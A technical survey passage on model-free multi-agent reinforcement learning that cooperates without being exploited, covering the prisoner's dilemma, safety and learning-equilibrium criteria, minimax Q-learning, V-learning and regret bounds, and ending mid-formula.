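# Model-free reinforcement learning that cooperates in unknown environments without being exploited

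## The problem of learning to cooperate in an unknown game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several such agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on the actions of all. If their interests partly coincide and partly conflict, the agents can gain by cooperating, but a single agent can often gain more by letting the others cooperate and giving nothing in return.

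In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) set out to construct a way of learning to cooperate in an unknown environment without being exploited by selfish agents. A selfish agent maximises its own reward and cooperates only if doing so increases that reward. "Partner" here means any other agent in the game, whether cooperative, selfish or hostile. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* splits much the same goal into two properties: security, meaning that antagonistic partners cannot exploit the agent, and efficiency, meaning that with willing partners it finds an outcome close to the best available to both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, but it is difficult to achieve both while still learning what the game is.

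### What the agent does not know

The agent lacks knowledge of the game, of the partner, and of how the partner will react.

In an unknown game, an agent does not know where its actions lead or what rewards they bring to itself or anyone else. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) consider agents that start with no information about the game. These agents lack even the probability distribution over possible games that game theorists usually assume, so an algorithm has to do well in every game of a given class.

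The partner may be a copy of the agent, a selfish learner, or a program that always defects. Brafman and Tennenholtz see no reason to expect agents from different designers to run the same learning algorithm, except in cooperative systems, and they treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the designers.

Learning to cooperate is harder when the partner also learns, even if the game is known. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that a partner with a fixed policy is effectively part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem and single-agent methods apply unchanged. If the partner learns too, the agent's own behaviour changes what it will face later. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this non-stationarity and counts it among the main obstacles in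 the field. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) reaches an impossibility result about adaptive partners even though its learner has the full table of payoffs from the start.

### Stochastic games and the running example

The standard model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each player, and a distribution over starting states. All players choose their actions at the same time. A player's policy maps each state to a probability distribution over that player's actions.

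In a repeated stochastic game, the players play the same stochastic game (the stage) repeatedly, and each tries to maximise its average payoff per stage. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* by Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), a stage continues after each step with probability $\gamma$; otherwise a new stage starts from the initial state. The test games have two players on a small grid, who move north, south, east or west or stand still. A move usually subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and reaching a goal cell adds 100. If both players try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides who gets it. The stage also ends when either player reaches one of its goals.

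The simplest repeated game has one state and one move per stage. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, and this report uses Jacq and colleagues' version as its running example. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the partner with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff works out to

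$$-2 - p + 2q .$$

An agent that cooperates therefore lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

Four values summarise the game. The cooperation value, an agent's average payoff when everyone follows the cooperative plan, is $V^c = -1$. The defection value, the most an agent can earn by deviating while its partner still cooperates, is $V^d = 0$. The punishment value, the most an agent can earn when its partner tries to hold its payoff down, is $V^r = -2$, because the partner sets $q = 0$ and the agent's best response is $p = 0$. The security value is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. It is also $-2$ here, because an agent that always defects gets $-2 + 2q$, which never falls below $-2$, and any cooperation lowers the worst case. Munoz de Cote and Littman use the fact that the punishment and security values are equal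 in two-player games of this kind.

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. In the usual notation, $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $S$ is the lone cooperator's payoff, $T$ is the lone defector's payoff (the temptation to defect) and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the usual conditions: $R > P$, $R > S$, $R > \tfrac{1}{2}(S+T)$, and at least one of $T > R$ (greed) and $P > S$ (fear). The running example, with $R=-1$, $S=-3$, $T=0$ and $P=-2$, satisfies all of them. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that the game is Chicken with greed alone and a Stag Hunt with fear alone. The formal definition is therefore a little wider than the verbal one.

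In a game with many states, defection may not be any single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended the ideas of cooperation and defection to such games by applying them to whole policies. Suppose an agent on a grid sees its partner step east. Whether that step was a defection depends on where the partner was heading and how much the step will harm others, and an agent new to the game knows neither.

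### Learning values without a model

A model-based learner estimates the rules of the environment, that is, $P$ and the reward functions, and then computes a policy from the estimates. A model-free learner skips the rules and learns from experience how much each action is worth. Q-learning is the best-known model-free method. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it makes the update

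$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a learner treats successive rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as one continuing task with a single state, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and currently values cooperating at −10 and defecting at −12. It cooperates, the partner defects, and the reward is −3. The bracket is the new estimate, $-3 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -12$, minus the old estimate of −10, which gives −2. The learner moves a tenth of the way, so its value for cooperating falls to −10.2. It never estimates how often the partner defects or what the payoff table looks like.

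Jacq and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is model-free, can learn about one policy while following another, and provably converges to the right values when there are finitely many states and actions. The convergence guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. Garrido-Merchán points out that the guarantee no longer holds when the partner is also learning.

### Why simple designs fail

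An agent that always cooperates earns −1 with a cooperative partner and −3 with a defector. It also teaches selfish learners to keep defecting, because a learner that tries both actions against it earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that plans for the worst case always defects. This guarantees it at least −2, and earns it 0 against a partner that always cooperates. But two such agents get −2 each when they could have got −1 each by cooperating, and a partner that would have returned cooperation never gets the chance. Assuming goodwill works no better. Munoz de Cote and Littman describe "friend" strategies, which assume that the partner is trying to maximise the agent's own payoff, and warn that these can do very badly when incentives are mixed. An agent using one expects its partner to cooperate and defects because that would give it the highest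 payoff, so two such agents also get −2 each.

A selfish Q-learner with no memory of earlier rounds learns to defect against any partner whose rate of cooperation is steady. Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in the current round, and the learner's estimate of the future is the same after either action because it has only one state. The value it assigns to defecting therefore drifts towards being 1 higher than the value it assigns to cooperating. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) reports the corresponding theory for two such learners, using an averaged version of the algorithm. There is always a resting point at which defection has the higher value, and never one at which cooperation does. *Learned Collusion* (2023) traces in simulation how learners get stuck in defection. When a partner mostly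 defects, occasionally trying cooperation only confirms that defecting is best.

In *Learned Collusion*, pairs of learners escape mutual defection fairly often for some settings, although a disorganised phase can follow that lowers their value estimates until they return to defecting. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) ran 1,000 simulations for each of several payoff tables and found that memoryless Q-learners settled on mutual defection only when the gains from cooperating were small. With large gains, they moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles. A designer can hardly rely on these cycles, because the learners cannot remember what their partner just did and so cannot respond to it.

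Memory changes the picture more. Bertrand and colleagues give each learner a record of the previous round and let it play a copy of itself, an arrangement called self-play. They prove that, from optimistic starting values and with a small learning rate and little exploration, the pair can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. It is a real result, with two limits that matter here. The proof depends on self-play, in their implementation a single table of values that both players share, so it offers no assurance about a stranger. And Pavlov is stable only if

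$$\gamma > \frac{T - R}{R - P},$$

which for the running example means $\gamma > 1$. No discount factor qualifies. Pavlov answers a defection with a single round of mutual defection, and with these payoffs that round costs the defector 1, exactly what the defection gained, and costs it later.

The agents could instead all maximise the sum of their rewards. They would learn to cooperate, since the sum is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one does and −4 when neither does. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in the published version of *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, warn that such a team is easily exploited as soon as one member turns selfish. Facing a constant defector, an agent that maximises the total still prefers cooperating (−3) to defecting (−4), so it keeps cooperating even if it learns that its partner always defects.

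### Cooperation under threat of punishment

All these designs except the learner with memory ignore what the partner did in the last round. Garrido-Merchán shows that in a repeated matrix game, policies that ignore history can sustain only outcomes that would be stable in a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection, but that one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

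The reasoning behind this is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it widely before anyone published it (*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, 2023). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The theorem states that when a game repeats forever and the players are patient enough, some equilibrium achieves any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its punishment value. The players agree on a plan and threaten to punish anyone who deviates, which they never have to do if the threat works. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates the bluntest version, the grim trigger, in which players punish a single deviation forever. In the running example, a deviator gains 1 once, by earning 0 instead of −1, and then loses 1 in every later round, by earning −2 instead of −1. A player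 who discounts the future does at least as well by cooperating whenever $\gamma \geq 1/2$, and a player who cares about the long-run average always does better by cooperating.

The theorem permits many equilibria, including lopsided ones, so the players also need a rule for choosing among them. Munoz de Cote and Littman choose the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In the prisoner's dilemma this is mutual cooperation, with a gain of 1 each. Their algorithm first computes how each player could limit the other's payoff and how much each can guarantee itself. It then searches for the joint plan and adds the punishments to it as threats. Every step requires the transition rule and both reward functions as input.

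An agent in an unknown game starts with two unlabelled actions and no payoff table. If it tries the first action and receives −3, the partner may have defected, or the action may simply be a bad one. Even if the agent also sees the partner's actions and rewards (perfect monitoring), it cannot fill in the payoff table until the two have played all four combinations, including the two in which one defects while the other cooperates. Punishment is also difficult, because the agent must know what hurts the partner to hold the partner's payoff down. Brafman and Tennenholtz identify the missing piece as a way to punish without knowing the payoffs at the start. Jacq and colleagues add that a program that plays an equilibrium, or tit-for-tat, from the first round is not a learning algorithm, because it needs knowledge that it could not yet have gained from play. A learner can at best converge to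 such behaviour.

Economists have shown that the folk theorem can still hold when players don't know the payoffs. Wiseman (2005), in *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, proves that patient players can experiment to learn which game they are in and then reach payoffs close to any reasonable target for that game, provided that they observe each other's actions and all receive the same information about the game. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, let players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. Their players still know the finite list of possible games, and the full theorem requires the signals to reveal which game it is even when a player deviates. Both results concern which equilibria exist. An agent without a list of possible games has to learn the plan and the punishment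 from experience, and some of its moves while learning will look exactly like defection to its partner.

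## What counts as not being exploitable

Researchers use "exploitation" for several different failures. Some use it to mean that the agent earns less than it could have guaranteed itself, others that a partner profits by cheating, and others that a partner earns more than the agent. A standard that rules out one of these failures may still allow the others.

### Safety

The simplest standard looks only at the agent's own payoff. Write $r_t$ for its reward in round $t$. The agent is safe if, for any small $\varepsilon > 0$ and any partner, its average over a long enough run satisfies

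$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\geq\; V^{\text{sec}} - \varepsilon, \qquad V^{\text{sec}} = \max_{\pi}\min_{\rho} U(\pi,\rho).$$

Here $U(\pi,\rho)$ is the agent's expected payoff when it plays $\pi$ and its partner plays $\rho$, and $V^{\text{sec}}$ is the security value, −2 in the running example.

Papers define the minimum differently. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* uses the highest payoff an agent can guarantee by always playing the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma this is still −2. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that randomises evenly guarantees itself an average of 0, but one that always plays the same action can lose every round. An agent that lost every round would therefore count as secure under this weaker definition. The paper accepts this because its learner never sees the payoff table, and because learning the stronger guarantee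 appears to make an agent unable to cooperate.

Regret, a related measure, is how much more the agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that researchers have proposed regret as a measure of exploitability, but that in some games an agent earns more in the long run by ignoring it. The usual definition assumes that the partner would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. Newer versions, such as the one in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), are meant to avoid this assumption.

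### No profitable deviation

Safety puts no limit on what a partner earns by cheating. Brafman and Tennenholtz address the partner's incentive directly. Let $U_i(M,\pi,\rho)$ be player $i$'s long-run average payoff in game $M$ when player 1 uses learning algorithm $\pi$ and player 2 uses $\rho$. The pair $(\pi,\rho)$ is a learning equilibrium if, for every game $M$ in the class and all alternative algorithms $\pi'$ and $\rho'$,

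$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho) \leq U_1(M,\pi,\rho) \quad\text{and}\quad U_2(M,\pi,\rho') \leq U_2(M,\pi,\rho).$$

In other words, neither designer gains by switching to another algorithm while the other keeps the original. Jacq and colleagues extend the definition to stochastic games and compare payoffs only after some stage $T_g$, which can differ between games.

Both inequalities cap the deviator's payoff, but neither requires cooperation or limits how much a deviation harms the other agent.

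Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, turn this yes-or-no test into a scale. Their rationality ratio divides what an agent can earn by deviating from an algorithm by what it earns by following it, when its partner follows the algorithm in both cases. If the ratio never exceeds 1, an agent never gains by deviating. They prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, for two classic methods: fictitious play, which responds to the partner's past frequencies of play, and regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past. The ratio requires positive payoffs, and adding a constant to all of them changes it. In the running example, always cooperating has a ratio of 4/3 when 4 is added to every payoff and 10/9 when 10 is added.

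### The Powers and Shoham criteria

An agent can be safe and still do poorly with a partner that it could easily have done well with. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore combine safety with two demands on performance. The designer first picks a target class of partners. Then, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there must be a time $T_0$ after which the agent's average payoff meets these bounds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

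- Against a partner in the target class, at least $V^{BR} - \varepsilon$, where $V^{BR}$ is the payoff of the best response to that partner.
- Against a copy of itself, at least $V^{\text{self}} - \varepsilon$, where $V^{\text{self}}$ is the agent's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Against anyone else, at least $V^{\text{sec}} - \varepsilon$.

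The target class is a parameter because no agent can respond well to every partner. If a partner's behaviour can depend arbitrarily on the whole history of play, its past moves may not help predict its next one.

The self-play condition is rather weak. If "equilibrium" means a single-round equilibrium, two copies that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma satisfy the condition, because mutual defection is the game's only such equilibrium. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) replaced the condition with Pareto efficiency, which rules out mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for one copy and at least as good for the other.

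### Never earning less than the partner

The relative standard compares the two players: the partner's average payoff must not exceed the agent's. In the running example, if the agent cooperates in a fraction $p$ of rounds and the partner in a fraction $q$, their averages are $-2-p+2q$ and $-2-q+2p$. The partner's lead is the difference,

$$3(p - q),$$

so the partner comes out ahead exactly when the agent cooperates more often than it does.

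*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) proves that, in a class of symmetric games repeated forever, a player who imitates whoever earned more cannot be beaten. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator that starts by cooperating switches to defection once its partner defects, because the partner earns 0 in that round and the imitator earns −3. It never switches back, since a defector never earns less than a cooperator in the same round. Imitation is therefore equivalent to the grim trigger strategy in this game, and the paper finds the same equivalence in the public goods game, where a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot.

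Comparing the agent's payoff with the other player's makes sense only if their positions are alike. If the other player has more to gain, the agent can get less than that player from a deal that benefits both, and refusing the deal would only reduce the agent's own payoff.

### Four strategies put to the test

The table compares four simple strategies in the running example, using long-run averages. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. For the Powers and Shoham criteria, the target class is the set of partners that cooperate with a fixed probability $q$. The best response to each is to defect, which earns $-2+2q$.

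| Strategy | Safety: lowest average | Deviation: partner's best average, against what a copy earns | Powers and Shoham criteria, with Pareto efficiency in self-play | Relative: partner's largest average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −3, fails | 0 against −1, fails | Fails: earns $-3+2q$ and is not safe | 3, fails |
| Always defect | −2, passes | −2 against −2, passes | Fails: earns −2 in self-play | 0, passes |
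| Tit-for-tat | −2, passes | −1 against −1, passes | Fails: earns $-2+q$ | 0, passes |
| Grim trigger | −2, passes | −1 against −1, passes | Fails: earns −1, not 0, if $q=1$ | 0, passes |

The entries for tit-for-tat follow from counting how often it cooperates. If the partner cooperates in $m$ of $T$ rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates at most $m+1$ times, once in the first round and at most once in response to each time the partner cooperated. Its total payoff is therefore at least $-2T + m - 1$. Against a permanent defector ($m=0$), it earns −3 in the first round and −2 in every later round. The partner's total is at most $-2T + m + 2$, so the partner does best in the long run by cooperating throughout, for an average of −1. A partner that alternates defection and cooperation earns 0 when it defects while tit-for-tat cooperates and −3 when it cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, for an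 average of −1.5.

The grim trigger nearly meets the Powers and Shoham criteria. A partner that cooperates with a fixed probability $q<1$ will eventually defect, and from then on the grim trigger plays the best response. But the expected wait for that first defection grows without bound as $q$ approaches 1, and if $q=1$ it never ends, so no single $T_0$ works for the whole class.

Always defecting passes three of the four tests, so a designer who wants cooperation needs a separate requirement for it, such as the self-play condition. The deviation column covers only one game, but a learning equilibrium has to hold for every game in the class.

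### Where safety and deterrence conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting both protects the agent and punishes its partner. Most games are less convenient. Powers and Shoham use this version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or yield:

| | Partner dares | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The most an agent can guarantee itself is 1, by always yielding. If its partner always dares, an agent that dares in a fraction $d$ of rounds averages $1-d$, so a safe agent has to yield almost every time, and the partner averages nearly 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never form a learning equilibrium in this game. This follows because each would have to average at least the nearly 4 it could get by always daring, but the two players' payoffs never total more than 5. The relative standard also conflicts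 with safety here, because an agent can avoid falling behind a constant darer only by daring back, which leaves both with 0.

Punishing a partner can also hurt the punisher. The punisher that Brafman and Tennenholtz describe ignores its own payoffs and tries only to minimise its partner's. In Chicken it dares, which limits the partner to 1 a round. Each player averages 2.5 by taking turns, so a partner that cheats on this arrangement ends up worse off. But a partner may keep daring anyway, out of spite or because of a bug, and the punisher then gets 0. If a crash gives each player −100 instead of 0, the security value is still 1 and daring is still the harshest punishment, but each round of punishing a stubborn partner leaves the agent 101 worse off than yielding would. The agent can therefore lose heavily even when the partner's deviation is unprofitable, as the definition requires.

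DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, require a narrower form of deterrence: the agent must hold a bully's long-run average reward to no more than the bully's fair share. Roughly, a bully is a partner whose fixed policy with limited memory leaves the agent less than its fair share however well it responds, and who would earn more than their own fair share if the agent played its safe strategy. In the game above, taking turns gives each player a fair share of 2.5, and a partner that always dares is a bully. As a trade-off, the safety guarantee excludes partners that would earn more than a fair share against the agent's safe strategy.

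The Powers and Shoham criteria can lead to the opposite behaviour. A constant darer has a fixed policy, so an agent that targets partners with fixed policies should yield to it. In Powers and Shoham's tournament, their algorithm always yielded to BullyMixed, a fixed strategy designed to profit from partners that play best responses. It therefore gave up the better outcome in games like Chicken. Yielding is the right choice in a single match against a partner that won't change its policy, but if other designers know that the agent yields, they have good reason to build agents that bully it.

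### Losses that long-run averages leave out

An average over infinitely many rounds ignores any finite loss. An agent that cooperates unconditionally for its first million rounds and then plays tit-for-tat falls a million points below its security value in those first rounds if its partner always defects. Its long-run average is still −2, so it is safe, and no partner can average more than −1 against it in the long run. But if its owner needs it for only half a million rounds, it never retaliates. The eventual retaliation also wouldn't deter an impatient partner. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after round 500 carries less than 1% of the total weight.

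The definition that Jacq and colleagues use has the same gap, since it excludes everything before stage $T_g$ from the comparison and sets no limit on $T_g$. Powers and colleagues exempt an initial period of experimentation and show that the resulting loss has less effect on the average payoff over time, although the agent never earns it back. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a period of $\tau$ rounds can lose at most $\tau$, and after another $2\tau/\varepsilon$ rounds this loss lowers the average by no more than $\varepsilon/2$. For 1,000 rounds of experimentation and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 200,000 further rounds.

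Exempting the early rounds can also hide lasting damage. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham consider a partner that either always cooperates or plays the grim trigger. An agent can find out which only by defecting, and if the partner plays the grim trigger, that one defection ends cooperation for good. No learner can therefore achieve the best possible payoff against both. Powers and Shoham propose two remedies. The first is to judge an agent only by what it can still achieve after an arbitrary opening. By this standard, an agent in the running example that has provoked the grim trigger still counts as playing optimally, even though it earns −2 forever instead of −1. The second is to narrow the target class, for instance to partners that give every action some positive probability after every history.

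Brafman and Tennenholtz tackle the delay with efficient learning equilibrium, which puts a deadline on both learning and punishment. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there must be a $T$, polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of actions $k$, such that for all $t \geq T$ each player's average over $t$ rounds comes within $\varepsilon$ of its payoff in some single-round Nash equilibrium. And if player 1 switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ in round $l$, then

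$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho,l+t) \leq U_1(M,\pi,\rho,l+t) + \varepsilon,$$

where the last argument is the number of rounds in the average, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. The same holds for player 2. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that a choice that pays soon and costs the agent only after exponentially many rounds "does not seem too irrational". Their benchmark is modest, since the single-round equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. They define a separate version, Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, that aims for the largest total payoff and allows the players to pay each other.

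A polynomial deadline can still be very distant. If 3 is added to every payoff in the running example, so that payoffs run from 0 to 3, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the formulas in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof give a $T$ of about $7 \times 10^{19}$ rounds. That is about two million years at a million rounds per second. The proof is loose, and a punisher with only four payoff cells to discover should need far less time. But the deadline only limits how the waiting time grows as games get larger, not how much an owner may lose in the first thousand rounds. Tit-for-tat does limit that loss in the running example, where its total never falls more than 1 below what constant defection would have guaranteed, but it has the cooperative action built in.

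## Guaranteeing a minimum payoff against any partner

Tit-for-tat can protect itself in the prisoner's dilemma because its designer knew which action was cooperation and which was defection. An agent in an unknown stochastic game has to learn how to protect itself, and it can find out which actions are dangerous only by taking them, possibly with a partner that is trying to reduce its payoff.

Most theory on this problem uses stages of fixed length, called episodes. The game runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the agent receives a payoff between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $V^{\mu,\nu}$ be the agent's expected total payoff in an episode when it follows policy $\mu$ and its partner follows $\nu$. The agent's security value per episode is $V^{*} = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu}$, usually called the minimax value or the Nash value in this literature.

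### Minimax Q-learning

Littman's minimax Q-learning, from 1994, adapts Q-learning to a partner that may do its worst. Its table has an entry $Q(s,a,b)$ for each state $s$, each action $a$ of the agent and each action $b$ of the partner. After a step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a,b)\right], \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{b}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b).$$

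Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by the agent's best action there, whereas minimax Q-learning uses the agent's best mix of actions against the most harmful reply, which it finds by solving a small linear program.

In the running example, with one round per stage, an agent that has learned the four payoffs therefore defects and values the state at −2, its security value.

The agent doesn't need to see its partner's rewards, but it must see its partner's actions to know which table entry to update. The table grows quickly with the number of partners, since three partners with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions. Exploration also depends on the partner, because the agent can't learn what an action would do if the partner never plays it.

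### V-learning

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) studies an agent that sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The agent can't learn the rules of the game however long it plays, because the same action in the same state can lead to different states depending on the partner's hidden action. An agent that explores first and then commits to a plan will therefore fail.

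Their algorithm is a version of V-learning, which earlier researchers had developed for self-play. For every state $s$ at every step $h$, the agent keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of the payoff still to come, a probability $\mu_h(a \mid s)$ for each of its own actions, an average loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each action, and a count $t$ of its visits. The estimates start at $H$, the highest possible payoff, and the probabilities start equal. On each visit the agent does the following:

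1. It draws an action $a$ from its current probabilities and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It moves its value estimate towards what it has just seen, plus a bonus $\beta_t$ that shrinks as visits accumulate:
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)V_h(s) + \alpha_t\left(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right).$$
3. It assigns the action $a$ the loss
$$\frac{H - r - V_{h+1}(s')}{\mu_h(a \mid s) + \eta_t}$$
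and every other action a loss of 0, and averages these into $L_h(s,\cdot)$ at the same rate $\alpha_t$.
4. It resets its probabilities in proportion to $\exp(-\eta_t L_h(s,a)/\alpha_t)$, so that actions with lower average losses become more likely.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the agent currently picks each of five moves with probability 1/5. It steps east, earns 0.2 and lands in a state that it values at 5. The loss is $10 - 0.2 - 5 = 4.8$. Dividing by 1/5 gives 24, ignoring the small number $\eta_t$ that keeps the result from becoming too large when the probability is tiny. The agent steps east on about one visit in five and records 0 for east on the others, so the recorded values average about 4.8 over many such visits.

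The last two steps form a bandit learner, which sees only the payoff of the action it took. This learner works even if an adversary picks the payoffs, so it can treat the partner's hidden actions as part of the adversary. A state's value estimate serves as feedback for the states one step earlier and isn't used to choose actions in that state. With high probability, the bonus keeps the estimate from falling below the security value.

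Because the agent has no table of joint actions, its guarantee doesn't depend on how many actions the partner has. Tian and colleagues extend the guarantee to any number of partners with any payoffs by treating all the partners as one player who might want to hurt the agent. The agent sees only its own rewards, so several partners look the same to it as one, and the guarantee holds even if they all collude.

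### Two kinds of regret

Theorists state such guarantees as bounds on regret. If the agent follows $\mu^k$ and its partner follows $\nu^k$ in episode $k$, the external regret and the Nash-value regret are

$$\text{Reg}_K = \max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\mu,\nu^k} - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right), \qquad \text{NR}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*} - V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right).$$

External regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and Nash-value regret compares it with the security value. If Nash-value regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall tends to zero and the agent is safe in the long run.

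External regret is a stricter measure than Nash-value regret. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates this with a rock-paper-scissors partner that plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. An agent that randomises evenly averages 0, which is its security value, so it has no Nash-value regret. If it had always played paper, it would have won every game in the first half and tied every game in the second, averaging 1/2. Its external regret after $K$ games is therefore about $K/2$.

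Simple bandit learners achieve low external regret in repeated matrix games. In games with many steps, Tian and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially long when the agent doesn't see its partner's actions. For any $H \geq 2$ they construct a game with at most two states per step, two actions for the agent and four for the partner, in which every algorithm has a worst-case external regret of order at least

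$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^{H}K},\; K\right\}.$$

The construction works like a combination lock. A secret string of $H$ bits determines the right move in each state, and the agent can earn the high reward at the end only if it makes the right move at every step. In each episode, the partner uses its hidden actions to scramble which state a right move leads to, so what the agent sees looks like coin flips whatever it does. Only the final reward reveals anything about the combination. One fixed policy makes the right move at every step in every episode, and external regret measures how much less the agent earns than that policy. There are about a million combinations for 20 steps and about a billion for 30.

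Seeing the partner's actions doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a regret lower bound of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ for an agent that sees them, even when the game has constant size and the partner follows one fixed policy with memory. The partner's policy can make the next state depend on everything that has happened in the episode, so the agent in effect faces an environment with a hidden state. A partner that picks at random among $H$ memoryless policies is almost as bad. If the partner revealed its whole policy after each episode, which a stranger's agent is unlikely to do, the agent could reduce its regret against the best memoryless policy to order $\sqrt{K}$, but the computation would still be intractable in general.

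The security value is a more modest target, but the agent must at least see the state to reach it. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) shows that even this target is hard to reach if each agent sees only its own observations and actions. Low regret becomes possible if the agent can see everyone's observations and actions after each episode, and if those observations together reveal enough about the state.

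### How fast the agent can approach its security value

For their version of V-learning, Tian and colleagues prove that Nash-value regret is at most of order

$$H^{2}(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$$

once $K$ is large enough, where $S$ is the largest number of states at any one step and $A$ is the number of the agent's actions. The self-play version doesn't carry over directly, because its bound for an arbitrary partner grows in proportion to $K$ and so guarantees nothing. The fix was to give recent experience more weight. A parameter $G$ sets how much, and the bound contains one term that grows with $\sqrt{GK}$ and another that grows with $K/G$. The best compromise produces the exponent 2/3.

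This bound doesn't improve when the partner is easy to learn about. Single-agent methods achieve external regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against a partner with a fixed policy. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) closed this gap with a new measure, empirical Nash-value regret. It replaces $V^{*}$ with the most the agent could guarantee if, at each state, its partner could choose only among the policies it used during the $K$ episodes. Against a fixed partner this measure equals external regret, and it is never smaller than Nash-value regret.

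In the running example, the new benchmark is $-2+2q$, where $q$ is the partner's lowest rate of cooperation in any episode. Against a partner that always cooperates, the benchmark is 0, which is above the security value of −2. If the partner defects with certainty in even one episode, the benchmark falls to −2.

Their algorithm divides the visits to each state into epochs of growing length. It starts a fresh bandit learner in each epoch and updates the value estimate only when the epoch ends. A second layer restarts the whole procedure when the partner seems to have changed. The regret is at most of order

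$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\right\},$$

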